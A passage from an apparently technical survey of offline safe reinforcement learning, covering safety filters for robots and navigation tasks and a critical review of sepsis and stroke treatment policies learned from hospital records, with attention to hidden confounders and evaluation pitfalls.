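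Clean data can still make another learner much safer. The constrained decision transformer, which tries to reach a stated reward at a stated cost, exceeded the budget by nearly half on two navigation tasks when trained on the full data. Haroon and Fleming retrained it on selections from the four certified tasks, and all 36 runs stayed within budget. When they raised the limit on unsafe data from 25% to 40%, it exceeded the budget for at least one selection on every navigation task. Plain imitation stayed within budget on 22 of 24 combinations of task and selection. Imitation averages the unsafe runs left in the data with the rest, whereas a learner that aims for high rewards favors them.

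### Spreading a failure to nearby states

Haroon and Fleming's filter removes unsafe runs from the imitation data, but it depends on a score learned from comparisons with unsafe clips. So, as in the navigation study, failures inform the evaluation but supply no actions.

Haroon and Fleming tested whether exact costs work better than a score learned from clips. They weighted individual logged steps by value, much as the navigation method does, using first the learned score, then the exact cost of each step, and then the exact discounted cost of the rest of the run. On each of the five tasks with a speed limit, the learned score gave a safe policy, while at least one of the exact values did not. With the exact values, costs reached 235 for the Half-cheetah and 169 for the Ant, against a budget of 20.

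With a speed limit, the exact cost of a step is zero until the robot breaks the limit, so a robot just below the limit has the same cost as one standing still. The learned score, by contrast, falls as a violation approaches, because it is fitted to comparisons of which of two whole clips was safer, and this spreads the penalty for a violation over neighbouring states. Haroon and Fleming regard this spreading as essential information, not as an approximation error.

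The experiment shows that exact costs are not enough, but it shows less clearly that spreading is the reason. The discounted cost also spreads a violation backwards in time, and the experiment found only that at least one exact value failed, so the other may have succeeded. Weighting single steps also worked poorly in general because it broke up manoeuvres that are safe only as a whole, so the final method selects complete runs.

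Spreading also requires a recorded failure. In the earlier example of a truck approaching a bend, the logs had none, so the straight line extended the safe states' values to the near-failure state instead.

### Working backwards from recorded violations

*Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) spreads failure labels to other states based on what the system can do, not on which states look alike. A state is *viable* if some choice of actions keeps the system safe from there on. The method starts with all states that are not themselves unsafe and removes states from this set in rounds. A state stays in the set if at least 10% of the actions recorded there led, without a violation, to a state that was still in the set after the previous round. If a car is heading for a wall and can no longer turn in time, the state one step from the wall is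 removed first, then the state two steps away, and so on.

The method provably recovers the right set if transitions are deterministic, the classifier is accurate, and the operator took a safe action often enough in each state the method should keep. If only one manoeuvre can save the system in some near-failure state and the operator used it 5% of the time, the method wrongly discards that state, which errs on the side of caution.

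Random transitions can cause the opposite error. If 15% of the recorded steps from a state end well, it may be that 15% of the actions always work, or that every action works only 15% of the time. The method keeps the state in both cases, even though no controller could make it safe in the second. The method also protects any state from which the logs contain a long enough safe run. Such a run proves that the state can be safe for that long if transitions are deterministic, but if they are random, the run may have been luck.

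Wang and Zhang first tested the method on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. They compared its results with a numerical solution for the same car. The method misclassified 0.42% of the unsafe states as safe and 0.62% of the safe states as unsafe. An earlier method, FISOR, misclassified no unsafe states but 5.5% of the safe ones, so the new method was more accurate but slightly less cautious. Wang and Zhang deliberately included many starts near the obstacle and extreme steering in the 200,000 logged steps, which a careful driver's logs would not contain.

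At deployment, a second network estimates the probability that an action leads to a surviving state without a violation, and permits the action if that estimate is at least 99%. Otherwise, the controller picks the candidate action with the lowest predicted cost. The controller that proposes actions imitates low-cost, high-reward runs, so here too the proposed actions do not come from the failures. Average costs were within the limit on all 17 benchmark tasks, usually by a wide margin.

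Training the safety networks on only a quarter of the data hardly changed the results on three tasks. This suggests that the full datasets had more records than the method needed. It does not show that the method works without recorded failures, because Wang and Zhang varied the amount of data, not the share of failures. If the logs contained no violations, every training label would be positive, so the method would exclude no states and permit everything.

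### Treating the unfamiliar as unsafe

When failure records are missing, a learner can instead assume that anything unlike the logs is dangerous. WSAC made a similar assumption in its safety proof. The methods below differ in what they compare with the logs.

#### Unfamiliar states

Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, use a barrier function, the kind of safety score used in the slippery-road simulation. A filter changes the controller's action just enough to stop the score from falling too fast. Training raises the score of recorded safe states and lowers that of recorded unsafe ones. Their method adds a step that samples random actions at each safe state, predicts the next states with a learned model, and lowers the highest scores among them. The rest of the training pushes a predicted state's score back up if it resembles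 recorded safe states, so only the other predicted states keep low scores.

This method therefore guards against unfamiliar states. It uses unfamiliar actions to find those states, but it does not penalise an unfamiliar action that the model predicts will lead to a familiar state.

In one test, a robot had to steer round an obstacle using images from above. The table gives the share of runs with a collision:

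| Filter | Imitation of all runs | Imitation of safe runs | Hand-designed controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 22% | not reported |
| Plain barrier function | 6% | 16% | 20% |
| Barrier function from safe records only | 14% | 10% | 80% |
| Conservative barrier function | 0% | 0% | 4% |

The published average collision rates are 1.3% with the conservative version of the filter, 14% with the plain one and 29% without a filter, but the 29% average leaves out the hand-designed controller. For the two controllers with results in all three cases, the averages are 0%, 11% and 29%. Each result comes from 50 runs, so an observed rate of zero is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 6%. Tabbara and Sibai give no formal guarantee.

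The filter that learned from safe records alone treated a state as unsafe when only unlikely actions led to it. It reduced collisions for the imitators, but the hand-designed controller still crashed in 80% of runs. In a simpler version of the task, without images, that controller crashed every time with this filter and never with the other two. The safe runs in that version lay close together, so the method labelled as unsafe states that other safe runs had passed through.

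#### Unfamiliar combinations of state and action

Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, raise the estimated cost of suspicious actions. They train a neural network to compress and reconstruct logged state-action pairs, then use it to generate new pairs. A generated pair counts as unsafe if a classifier predicts high costs within the next several steps, and as unfamiliar if the network reconstructs it unusually badly, for example worse than 95% of the real pairs. The learner then fits its Q-function for cost to the logs while keeping the average estimate for the generated pairs at or above the cost limit.

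This method can flag a state-action pair when only the state or only the action is unfamiliar. Without recorded costs, the classifier can't be trained, so only the check for unfamiliar pairs remains.

A proof shows how strong the penalty must be for the estimates to reach the limit. But it divides by how often each pair occurs in the logs, so it does not cover pairs that never occur there. The training constraint also applies to an average, so a high estimate for one generated pair can offset a low estimate for another.

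Another way to avoid unfamiliar actions is to keep the new policy close to the logged one. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, do this and prove that the new policy's expected discounted cost exceeds the logged policy's by at most

(c_max + γ · a) · √(2D) / (1 − γ)²

Here c_max is the highest cost of one step, D is an upper limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies in any state, and a is a correction term. If γ = 0.9 and c_max = 1, the total cost cannot exceed 10. Even without the correction term, D = 0.01 allows an increase of 14, which is more than the highest possible total cost. To keep the increase below 1, D would have to be below 0.00005. The bound is therefore useful only for a policy almost identical to the logged one.

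#### Unfamiliar transitions

The latent safety filter of Seo and colleagues uses a world model that compresses each camera image into a *latent state* and predicts how an action will change that state. The filter uses these predictions to reject actions that would lead to failure.

The wooden-block game Jenga shows why recorded failures may not be enough. A robot arm had to pull a block from a tower and place it on top. Of the 720 runs in the data, 480 succeeded, 90 failed and 150 were random movements without contact. One run in eight failed, but a tower can fall in far more ways than 90 examples can show.

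Seo and colleagues show that a world model can wrongly predict failures missing from its training data. They trained one on images of a simulated car that never showed it in one forbidden region. When the model predicted the result of driving into that region, the car jumped to a safe place in the next predicted image. That image resembled the training images, so a check on predicted states alone would have missed the error.

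The filter therefore checks each transition, meaning the current latent state and action. Several networks predict the result, and strong disagreement between them indicates that the logs contain little similar experience. The filter treats such a transition as a failure and works backwards from it, so the robot also avoids states that would inevitably lead to one.

The filter raises an alarm when disagreement exceeds a threshold calibrated on held-out runs. This calibration limits how often the filter raises an alarm about familiar transitions, but not how many dangerous transitions it misses.

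In a test with 1,000 safe runs and no recorded failures, the method recognised 95% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones. A check based on latent states alone recognised only 56% of the unsafe states.

A harder simulation asked a robot arm to pull out the middle block of a stack of three. The results come from 1,000 random starting positions for each method:

| Filter | Failed | Ran out of time |
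|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% |
| Recorded failures only | 30% | 1% |
| Successful runs only, with a check for unfamiliar transitions | 28% | 1% |
| Recorded failures and a check for unfamiliar transitions | 20% | 8% |

Failure records and the check for unfamiliar transitions reduced failures by 11 and 13 percentage points separately, and by 21 together. They therefore seem to prevent mostly different failures, although the filter in the third row also had fewer runs to learn from. Two filters that used general pessimism instead of checking for unfamiliar transitions failed in 33% and 41% of runs.

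These results limit what one can conclude from the survival instinct. Staying close to successful data helped, but the robot still failed in more than a quarter of its attempts, and adding examples of failure clearly helped further.

On the real Jenga tower, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 runs that had ended in a collapse and let the filter intervene. It failed less often than the filter that accounted only for recorded failures. They do not claim a guarantee for the whole system, and they note that a world model can also be wrong about familiar transitions.

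### An action that is familiar and dangerous

A hidden confounder produces errors of exactly this kind. In the two-state example, action 1 has many records and no failures, although it is far more dangerous than action 0, which has a few recorded failures. None of the methods in this section was designed for such logs, but their definitions show what they would do:

| Method | What it avoids | Effect in the two-state example |
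|---|---|---|
| Survival instinct | Actions after which the records stop | Favours action 1, because its records never stop at a failure |
| Collisions as warnings | Actions with low values because of recorded failures | Gives action 1 more weight than action 0 |
| Monotone viability | Actions with less than a 99% chance of reaching a surviving state | Permits action 1 (100%) and rejects action 0 (96.7%) |
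| Conservative barrier function | Unfamiliar states | Permits action 1, because the predicted next state is familiar and safe |
| Pessimistic cost estimates | Unsafe or unfamiliar pairs of state and action | Does not raise the cost of action 1 |
| Latent safety filter | Known failures and unfamiliar transitions | Permits action 1, because the networks agree about it |

The checks for unfamiliar data could flag action 1 if the operator had used it only a few times. But the warning would disappear as the logs grew, as would penalties based on record counts.

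Certified curation fails differently, because its certificate would still be true. The certificate covers only the number of unsafe runs in a fixed dataset, not the effects of actions. Suppose the method keeps only ten-step runs without a failure. All the logged failures happened under action 0, so removing the failed runs raises the share of action 1 from 25% to 25.6%. An imitator that cannot see w is then safe on 84.7% of steps, slightly less than the 85% it would reach by imitating every run, and it survives ten steps only 19% of the time.

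Something similar could happen in Jenga. Suppose the person who recorded the successful runs could feel how tightly each block sat and steadily pulled out only the loose ones. The cameras would record many steady pulls and no tower that fell because of one. The networks would all predict that a steady pull is safe, so the filter would let the robot pull a tight block. The images would become unfamiliar only when the tower began to lean, when it might be too late to save it.

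## Retrospective studies of hospital records

Intensive-care doctors act on things that the record omits, like the person in the Jenga example who could feel which blocks were loose. A patient's colour, a surgeon's remark or a family's wishes can change the treatment without appearing in the charted numbers. Researchers have nevertheless trained many treatment policies on such charts. Their usual test case is sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors keep up the patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but excess fluid can collect in the lungs.

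A widely known example is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. It divides each stay into four-hour steps and groups patients' conditions into 750 states. Its 25 actions combine five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor. The reward is 100 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −100 otherwise. The policy takes the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

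### Scoring a policy on past patients

Researchers also score such policies on old records. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), which built a tool for presenting the AI Clinician's advice, describes a method called *weighted importance sampling*. It averages the outcomes of past patients and gives more weight to those whose doctors happened to do what the policy advises:

weight = product over all steps of π(u | x) / b(u | x)

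score = Σ (weight · outcome) / Σ weight

Other studies use fitted-Q evaluation, or build a simulator from the records and test the policy on simulated patients. All these methods rely on logged outcomes, so a hidden confounder distorts the score as well as the Q-function. In the two-state example, each method gives a perfect score to a policy that always takes action 1.

*Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple case where the score is misleading. Doctors treat sick patients aggressively, but these patients still die more often than healthy ones. Suppose half of 1,000 patients are sick, and treatment cuts their mortality from 50% to 30%. Mortality among the healthy patients is 2% with or without treatment.

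| Patients | Number | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, untreated | 450 | 9 |
| Healthy, treated | 50 | 1 |
| Sick, untreated | 50 | 25 |
| Sick, treated | 450 | 135 |

Mortality is 6.8% among untreated patients and 17% overall. If the record omits who was sick, a policy of never treating anyone seems to prevent 60% of deaths, but using it would raise mortality to 26%. Ji and colleagues point out a similar problem in sepsis research, where policies that give no drugs have scored well on the same tests that researchers use to justify learned policies.

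Studies of treatment timing face the same difficulty. In 2025, *JAMA* published a reinforcement learning study by Kalimouttou and colleagues on when to start vasopressin, a drug that raises blood pressure, in septic shock. If doctors add vasopressin mostly when other treatment is failing, patients who get it late will be sicker in ways the record only partly captures, and starting early will look better than it is.

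### How few patients remain

The score also depends on how many past patients received the treatment that the policy advises. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, trained several sepsis policies on 18,923 hospital stays and kept a fifth of the data, about 3,785 stays, for testing. Their main policy chose nearly the same doses as the doctors on 54.9% of steps, and their most conventional one did so on 90.9%. If agreement at each step is independent of agreement at the others, the number of test patients treated as the policy advises throughout falls as follows:

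| Steps | Policy with 54.9% agreement | Policy with 90.9% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,078 | 3,441 |
| 5 | 189 | 2,349 |
| 10 | 9 | 1,458 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 562 |

Mortality under the doctors' treatment was 6.32%, so nine such patients have less than an even chance of including a death. In reality, the doctors and the policy probably agree most often on stable patients, whom both leave alone. More patients would then remain than the table suggests, but they would provide little information about near-failure states.

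Importance sampling can use partial matches if the policy sometimes chooses other actions, but a few patients then tend to dominate the score. The *effective sample size*, (Σ weight)² / Σ weight², measures this. If 98 patients have a weight of 1 and two have a weight of 50, those two carry about half the total weight, and all 100 are equivalent to fewer than eight equally weighted patients. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) reports an effective sample size of 0.21% for a study of stroke drugs with only two decisions per patient. For the full cohort of 44,894 patients, that is equivalent to about 94.

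The AI Clinician's recommendations often rest on very few patients too. Ji and colleagues rebuilt it from the same database, MIMIC-III, using 20,090 intensive-care admissions. In one state, where most readings were normal, doctors usually gave very little fluid and no vasopressor, while the policy advised 848 millilitres of fluid and a vasopressor. Doctors had given the advised treatment on only six of 632 visits to the state, and all six patients survived. Of the 161 patients who received the usual treatment, 13 died. Even if the advised treatment were no better than the usual one, there would be a 60% chance of all six patients surviving.

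This was a common pattern. In the 100 states where doctors most rarely took the action the policy recommended, that action appeared in the records 6.4 times on average, while the most common action appeared 154.5 times. Doctors usually gave no vasopressor in 99 of these states, but the policy recommended one in 87. Pessimism would help here, because with a penalty of one over the square root of the count, the recommended treatment in the example scores 0.59 and the usual one 0.84.

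### Comfort care and medical dead-ends

Ji and colleagues also compared simulated courses of treatment with doctors' notes. One patient had collapsed with fluid around a lung and a large mass in the lung that proved to be advanced cancer. Twelve days after the recorded period ended, the doctors, the patient and his family chose comfort care, and he died shortly afterwards. All five simulations of the learned policy predicted that he would survive for 90 days, although the policy gave only modest amounts of fluids and vasopressors. Ji and colleagues suggest that the model may have lacked information about conditions such as lung cancer.

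A decision to give comfort care is a hidden confounder when the record omits it, because it leads doctors to withdraw treatment and also makes death more likely. Liao and colleagues, citing Ji and colleagues and a 2026 paper by Ren and Liao, warn that a learner may copy this pattern and give unsafe advice. The danger is greatest for a patient whose readings look like those of patients in comfort care but who wants full treatment and could benefit from it.

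The AI Clinician's designers tried to exclude patients who were probably receiving comfort care. Their rule, which Ji and colleagues kept, removes patients who received vasopressors, were off them when data collection ended, and died within 24 hours of that point. It doesn't remove patients like the man with lung cancer, who died much later. It can also remove patients who died because doctors stopped vasopressors too soon, even though a learner could use their records to estimate the risk of stopping.

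Suppose doctors stop vasopressors in 100 patients with the same readings, 80 of whom have recovered and 20 of whom are moving to comfort care. If the 20 die within a day and the others survive, the survival rate after stopping is 80% in the full records and 100% if the study excludes the comfort-care patients. Neither figure measures the risk of stopping the drug in a patient who still needs it.

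Records of deaths can also serve as warnings, as collision records did for the navigation robots. In 2021, Fatemi and colleagues studied *medical dead-ends*, states in which a patient will die regardless of treatment. With survival as the reward, every action in such a state has a true Q-value of zero, so a careful policy would avoid treatments that lead there.

Hidden causes can make these states hard to recognise. Fluids and vasopressors could not have cured the man with lung cancer, yet the learned model predicted survival. The opposite error can occur when doctors usually withdraw treatment from patients with certain readings. Nearly all those patients die, so a condition that some could survive looks like a dead-end. A policy that withdraws treatment in that condition would never produce the records needed to correct the mistake.

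### Keeping simulated patients within the data

Yan and colleagues designed Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning (OGSRL) for a different problem. Methods such as conservative Q-learning discourage unfamiliar treatments, but a series of familiar treatments can still bring a patient into a condition the records do not cover. OGSRL therefore restricts conditions and treatments together.

First, a classifier called the *guardian* draws a boundary around the recorded combinations of condition and treatment. In the theory, the boundary is a polynomial surface enclosing the smallest region that leaves out no more than a chosen share of the records. In the experiments, the guardian instead estimates how densely the records fill each region and rejects combinations below a cut-off. A simulator then predicts each patient's next condition from similar past patients, and an optimiser searches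 for the policy with the highest reward that satisfies

E[ Σ_h γ^h · g(x_h, u_h) ] ≤ c

where h counts the steps and g is 1 outside the boundary and 0 inside it. Two further constraints limit how often the patient's oxygen saturation falls below 92% and urine output below 0.5 millilitres per kilogram per hour.

The boundary constraint limits the chance that a patient leaves the recorded region. Any patient who leaves within H steps adds at least γ^H to the sum, so the probability of leaving in that time is at most c/γ^H. With γ = 0.99 and H = 20, c must be at most about 0.041 to keep this bound at or below 5%. For real patients, the bound also depends on the simulator's accuracy.

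Yan and colleagues also give a formula for how many records the guardian needs, but it appears to contain an error. When its two coverage levels differ by 0.01, the formula gives only 13 records for 95% confidence, even though the conditions and treatments together have 15 dimensions. It seems to square the number of records, whereas the standard inequality for proportions squares the difference between the levels and would require about 15,000 records.

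The results below come from the test patients and the simulator. Estimated mortality is the share of simulated patients who die before the simulation ends.

| Policy | Steps that match the doctors | Estimated mortality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | not applicable | 6.32% | 73.5 |
| Conservative Q-learning with guardian | 90.9% | 5.53% | 110.3 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 78.9% | 4.86% | 93.3 |
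| OGSRL without safety constraints | 57.1% | 2.32% | 112.3 |
| OGSRL | 54.9% | 1.38% | 111.0 |
| OGSRL without guardian | 0.004% | not available | 7.7 |

OGSRL's estimated mortality is 78% lower than the doctors', and its reward is 51% higher. Without the guardian, the policy almost never agreed with the doctors and its reward fell sharply. But among the policies with a mortality estimate, those that agreed less with the doctors had lower estimates, so the largest claimed benefits have the least support from past patients' records.

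The gain in reward is also a poor measure of survival. Conservative Q-learning with the guardian earned almost the same reward as OGSRL, but its estimated mortality was only 12.5% below the doctors'. The reward at each step is one divided by the SOFA score, which rises from 0 to 24 as more organs fail. An improvement from 2 to 1 adds 0.5 to the reward, while an improvement from 12 to 8 adds only 0.04, so improvements in the sickest patients affect the reward least. The published average rewards exceed 20, the maximum for 20 steps with scores of 1 or more, so they must use another scale or a special value for a score of zero.

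The simulator is another source of doubt. Yan and colleagues trained OGSRL in a simulator that predicts from similar past patients, then evaluated it in another of the same kind, built from the complete dataset. If the optimiser exploits an error in the first simulator, the second may well contain the same error. Such errors can be large. When Ji and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician, 52.8% of simulated stays that led to discharge and survival ended with the patient on a vasopressor, compared with 4.9% of real ones. They traced this partly to the data processing, which cut long stays short and kept only the highest dose in each four-hour step.

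### What the mortality estimate assumes

Yan and colleagues assume that a patient's next condition depends only on the recorded condition and the treatment. They describe the condition with 13 features, including age, oxygen levels and urine output, but omit blood pressure, which doctors give vasopressors to raise. Two patients can therefore have the same recorded features when only one has dangerously low blood pressure, which makes blood pressure a hidden confounder.

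Like the earlier checks for unfamiliar data, the guardian cannot correct this. In the example of 1,000 patients, it would allow a policy of never treating anyone, because half the records show untreated patients. A simulator built from those records would put mortality under that policy at 6.8%. Adding blood pressure would correct one omission, because the hospital recorded it.

A learner can also use a patient's history to make up for some missing features. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) did this with recurrent networks, which summarise earlier readings, on 47,144 stays. But these readings may not reflect a conversation with the family or something a doctor noticed at the bedside. Proxies and sensitivity models could address such causes, but the 78% estimate does not account for them.

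### Checking for balance

Researchers who estimate treatment effects from observational data often check *covariate balance*. They weight each patient by one over the estimated probability of the treatment that patient received. If the estimates are right, the recorded features of each weighted treatment group should resemble those of the whole population. In *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026) applied this check to sepsis records, using the AI Clinician's 25 actions and up to 18 steps.

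The remaining imbalance exceeded the conventional limit of 0.25. Weighting improved the balance for only the first three steps in the training data and the first two in the test data. When fluids were the only treatment, which left five actions, weighting helped for five steps in the training data and four in the test data. Spear and colleagues conclude that either existing studies have a high risk of bias or the check is unsuitable for long sequences of treatment.

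The check is suspect from the second step onwards because it compares the conditions of patients whose earlier treatment differed, and a treatment that works will make those conditions differ. Suppose doctors toss a coin to decide who receives a drug that raises blood pressure by 10 points. There is no confounding, but at the next step the treated patients have higher blood pressure, which the check counts as imbalance. A better test would compare patients who had received the same treatment up to that step.

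Passing the check would not rule out hidden confounding either. Weights based on the correct overall frequencies, b(u | x), balance patients' recorded features at the first step even if the doctors also acted on w. Spear and colleagues accept that balance is necessary but not sufficient for a valid estimate.

Their evidence on sample size does not depend on the disputed comparison. With 25 actions, there are 625 possible two-step treatments and 390,625 possible four-step treatments. If the 20,090 admissions in Ji and colleagues' data were spread evenly, there would be about 32 admissions for each two-step treatment, but only one for about every 19 four-step treatments.

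Spear and colleagues also found that capping extreme weights, which analysts often do to stop a few patients from dominating the result, hides the problem. In long sequences, nearly every weight reaches the cap, so nearly all patients count equally and the weighting adjusts for almost nothing. The measured balance then looks stable because it is close to the unweighted balance.

### When the reward measures how sick patients were

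Rhee's stroke study found that even a recorded cause of the outcome can distort an evaluation. The reward depended mainly on disability after three months, and patients' condition before treatment explained 70% of the variation in that outcome. In one version, fitted-Q evaluation estimated a gain of 0.0101 for the learned policy over the doctors (p = 0.0002). After Rhee subtracted the disability and early deterioration predicted from each patient's condition before treatment, the estimated gain fell to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant.

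An exact evaluation would have given the same gain with and without the correction, because subtracting an amount fixed before treatment lowers every policy's value equally. The fall in gain therefore suggests that learning or evaluation failed to separate severity from treatment, even though the 421 recorded features included severity. The corrected reward also dropped a penalty for death and a bonus for good recovery, which may explain part of the change. The comparison of disability after one year avoids this problem because its reward never included those terms, and there the gain fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

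The original result had passed a sensitivity check called the E-value, which estimates how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to explain the gain. The error came through the reward and a recorded variable, so the check could not detect it. Rhee also compared fitted-Q evaluation with gains read directly from the learned Q-function. Over about 450 training runs, the direct estimates were 5 to 131 times larger, so a learned Q-function should not be used to evaluate the policy derived from it.

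Ji, Yan, Spear, Rhee and their colleagues all worked from existing records, and none tested a learned policy on new patients. Rhee suggests using differences between mild and severe strokes to design a randomised trial. If OGSRL's mortality estimate were right, a randomised trial of its policy would need only about 235 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall in mortality from 6.32% to 1.38%.
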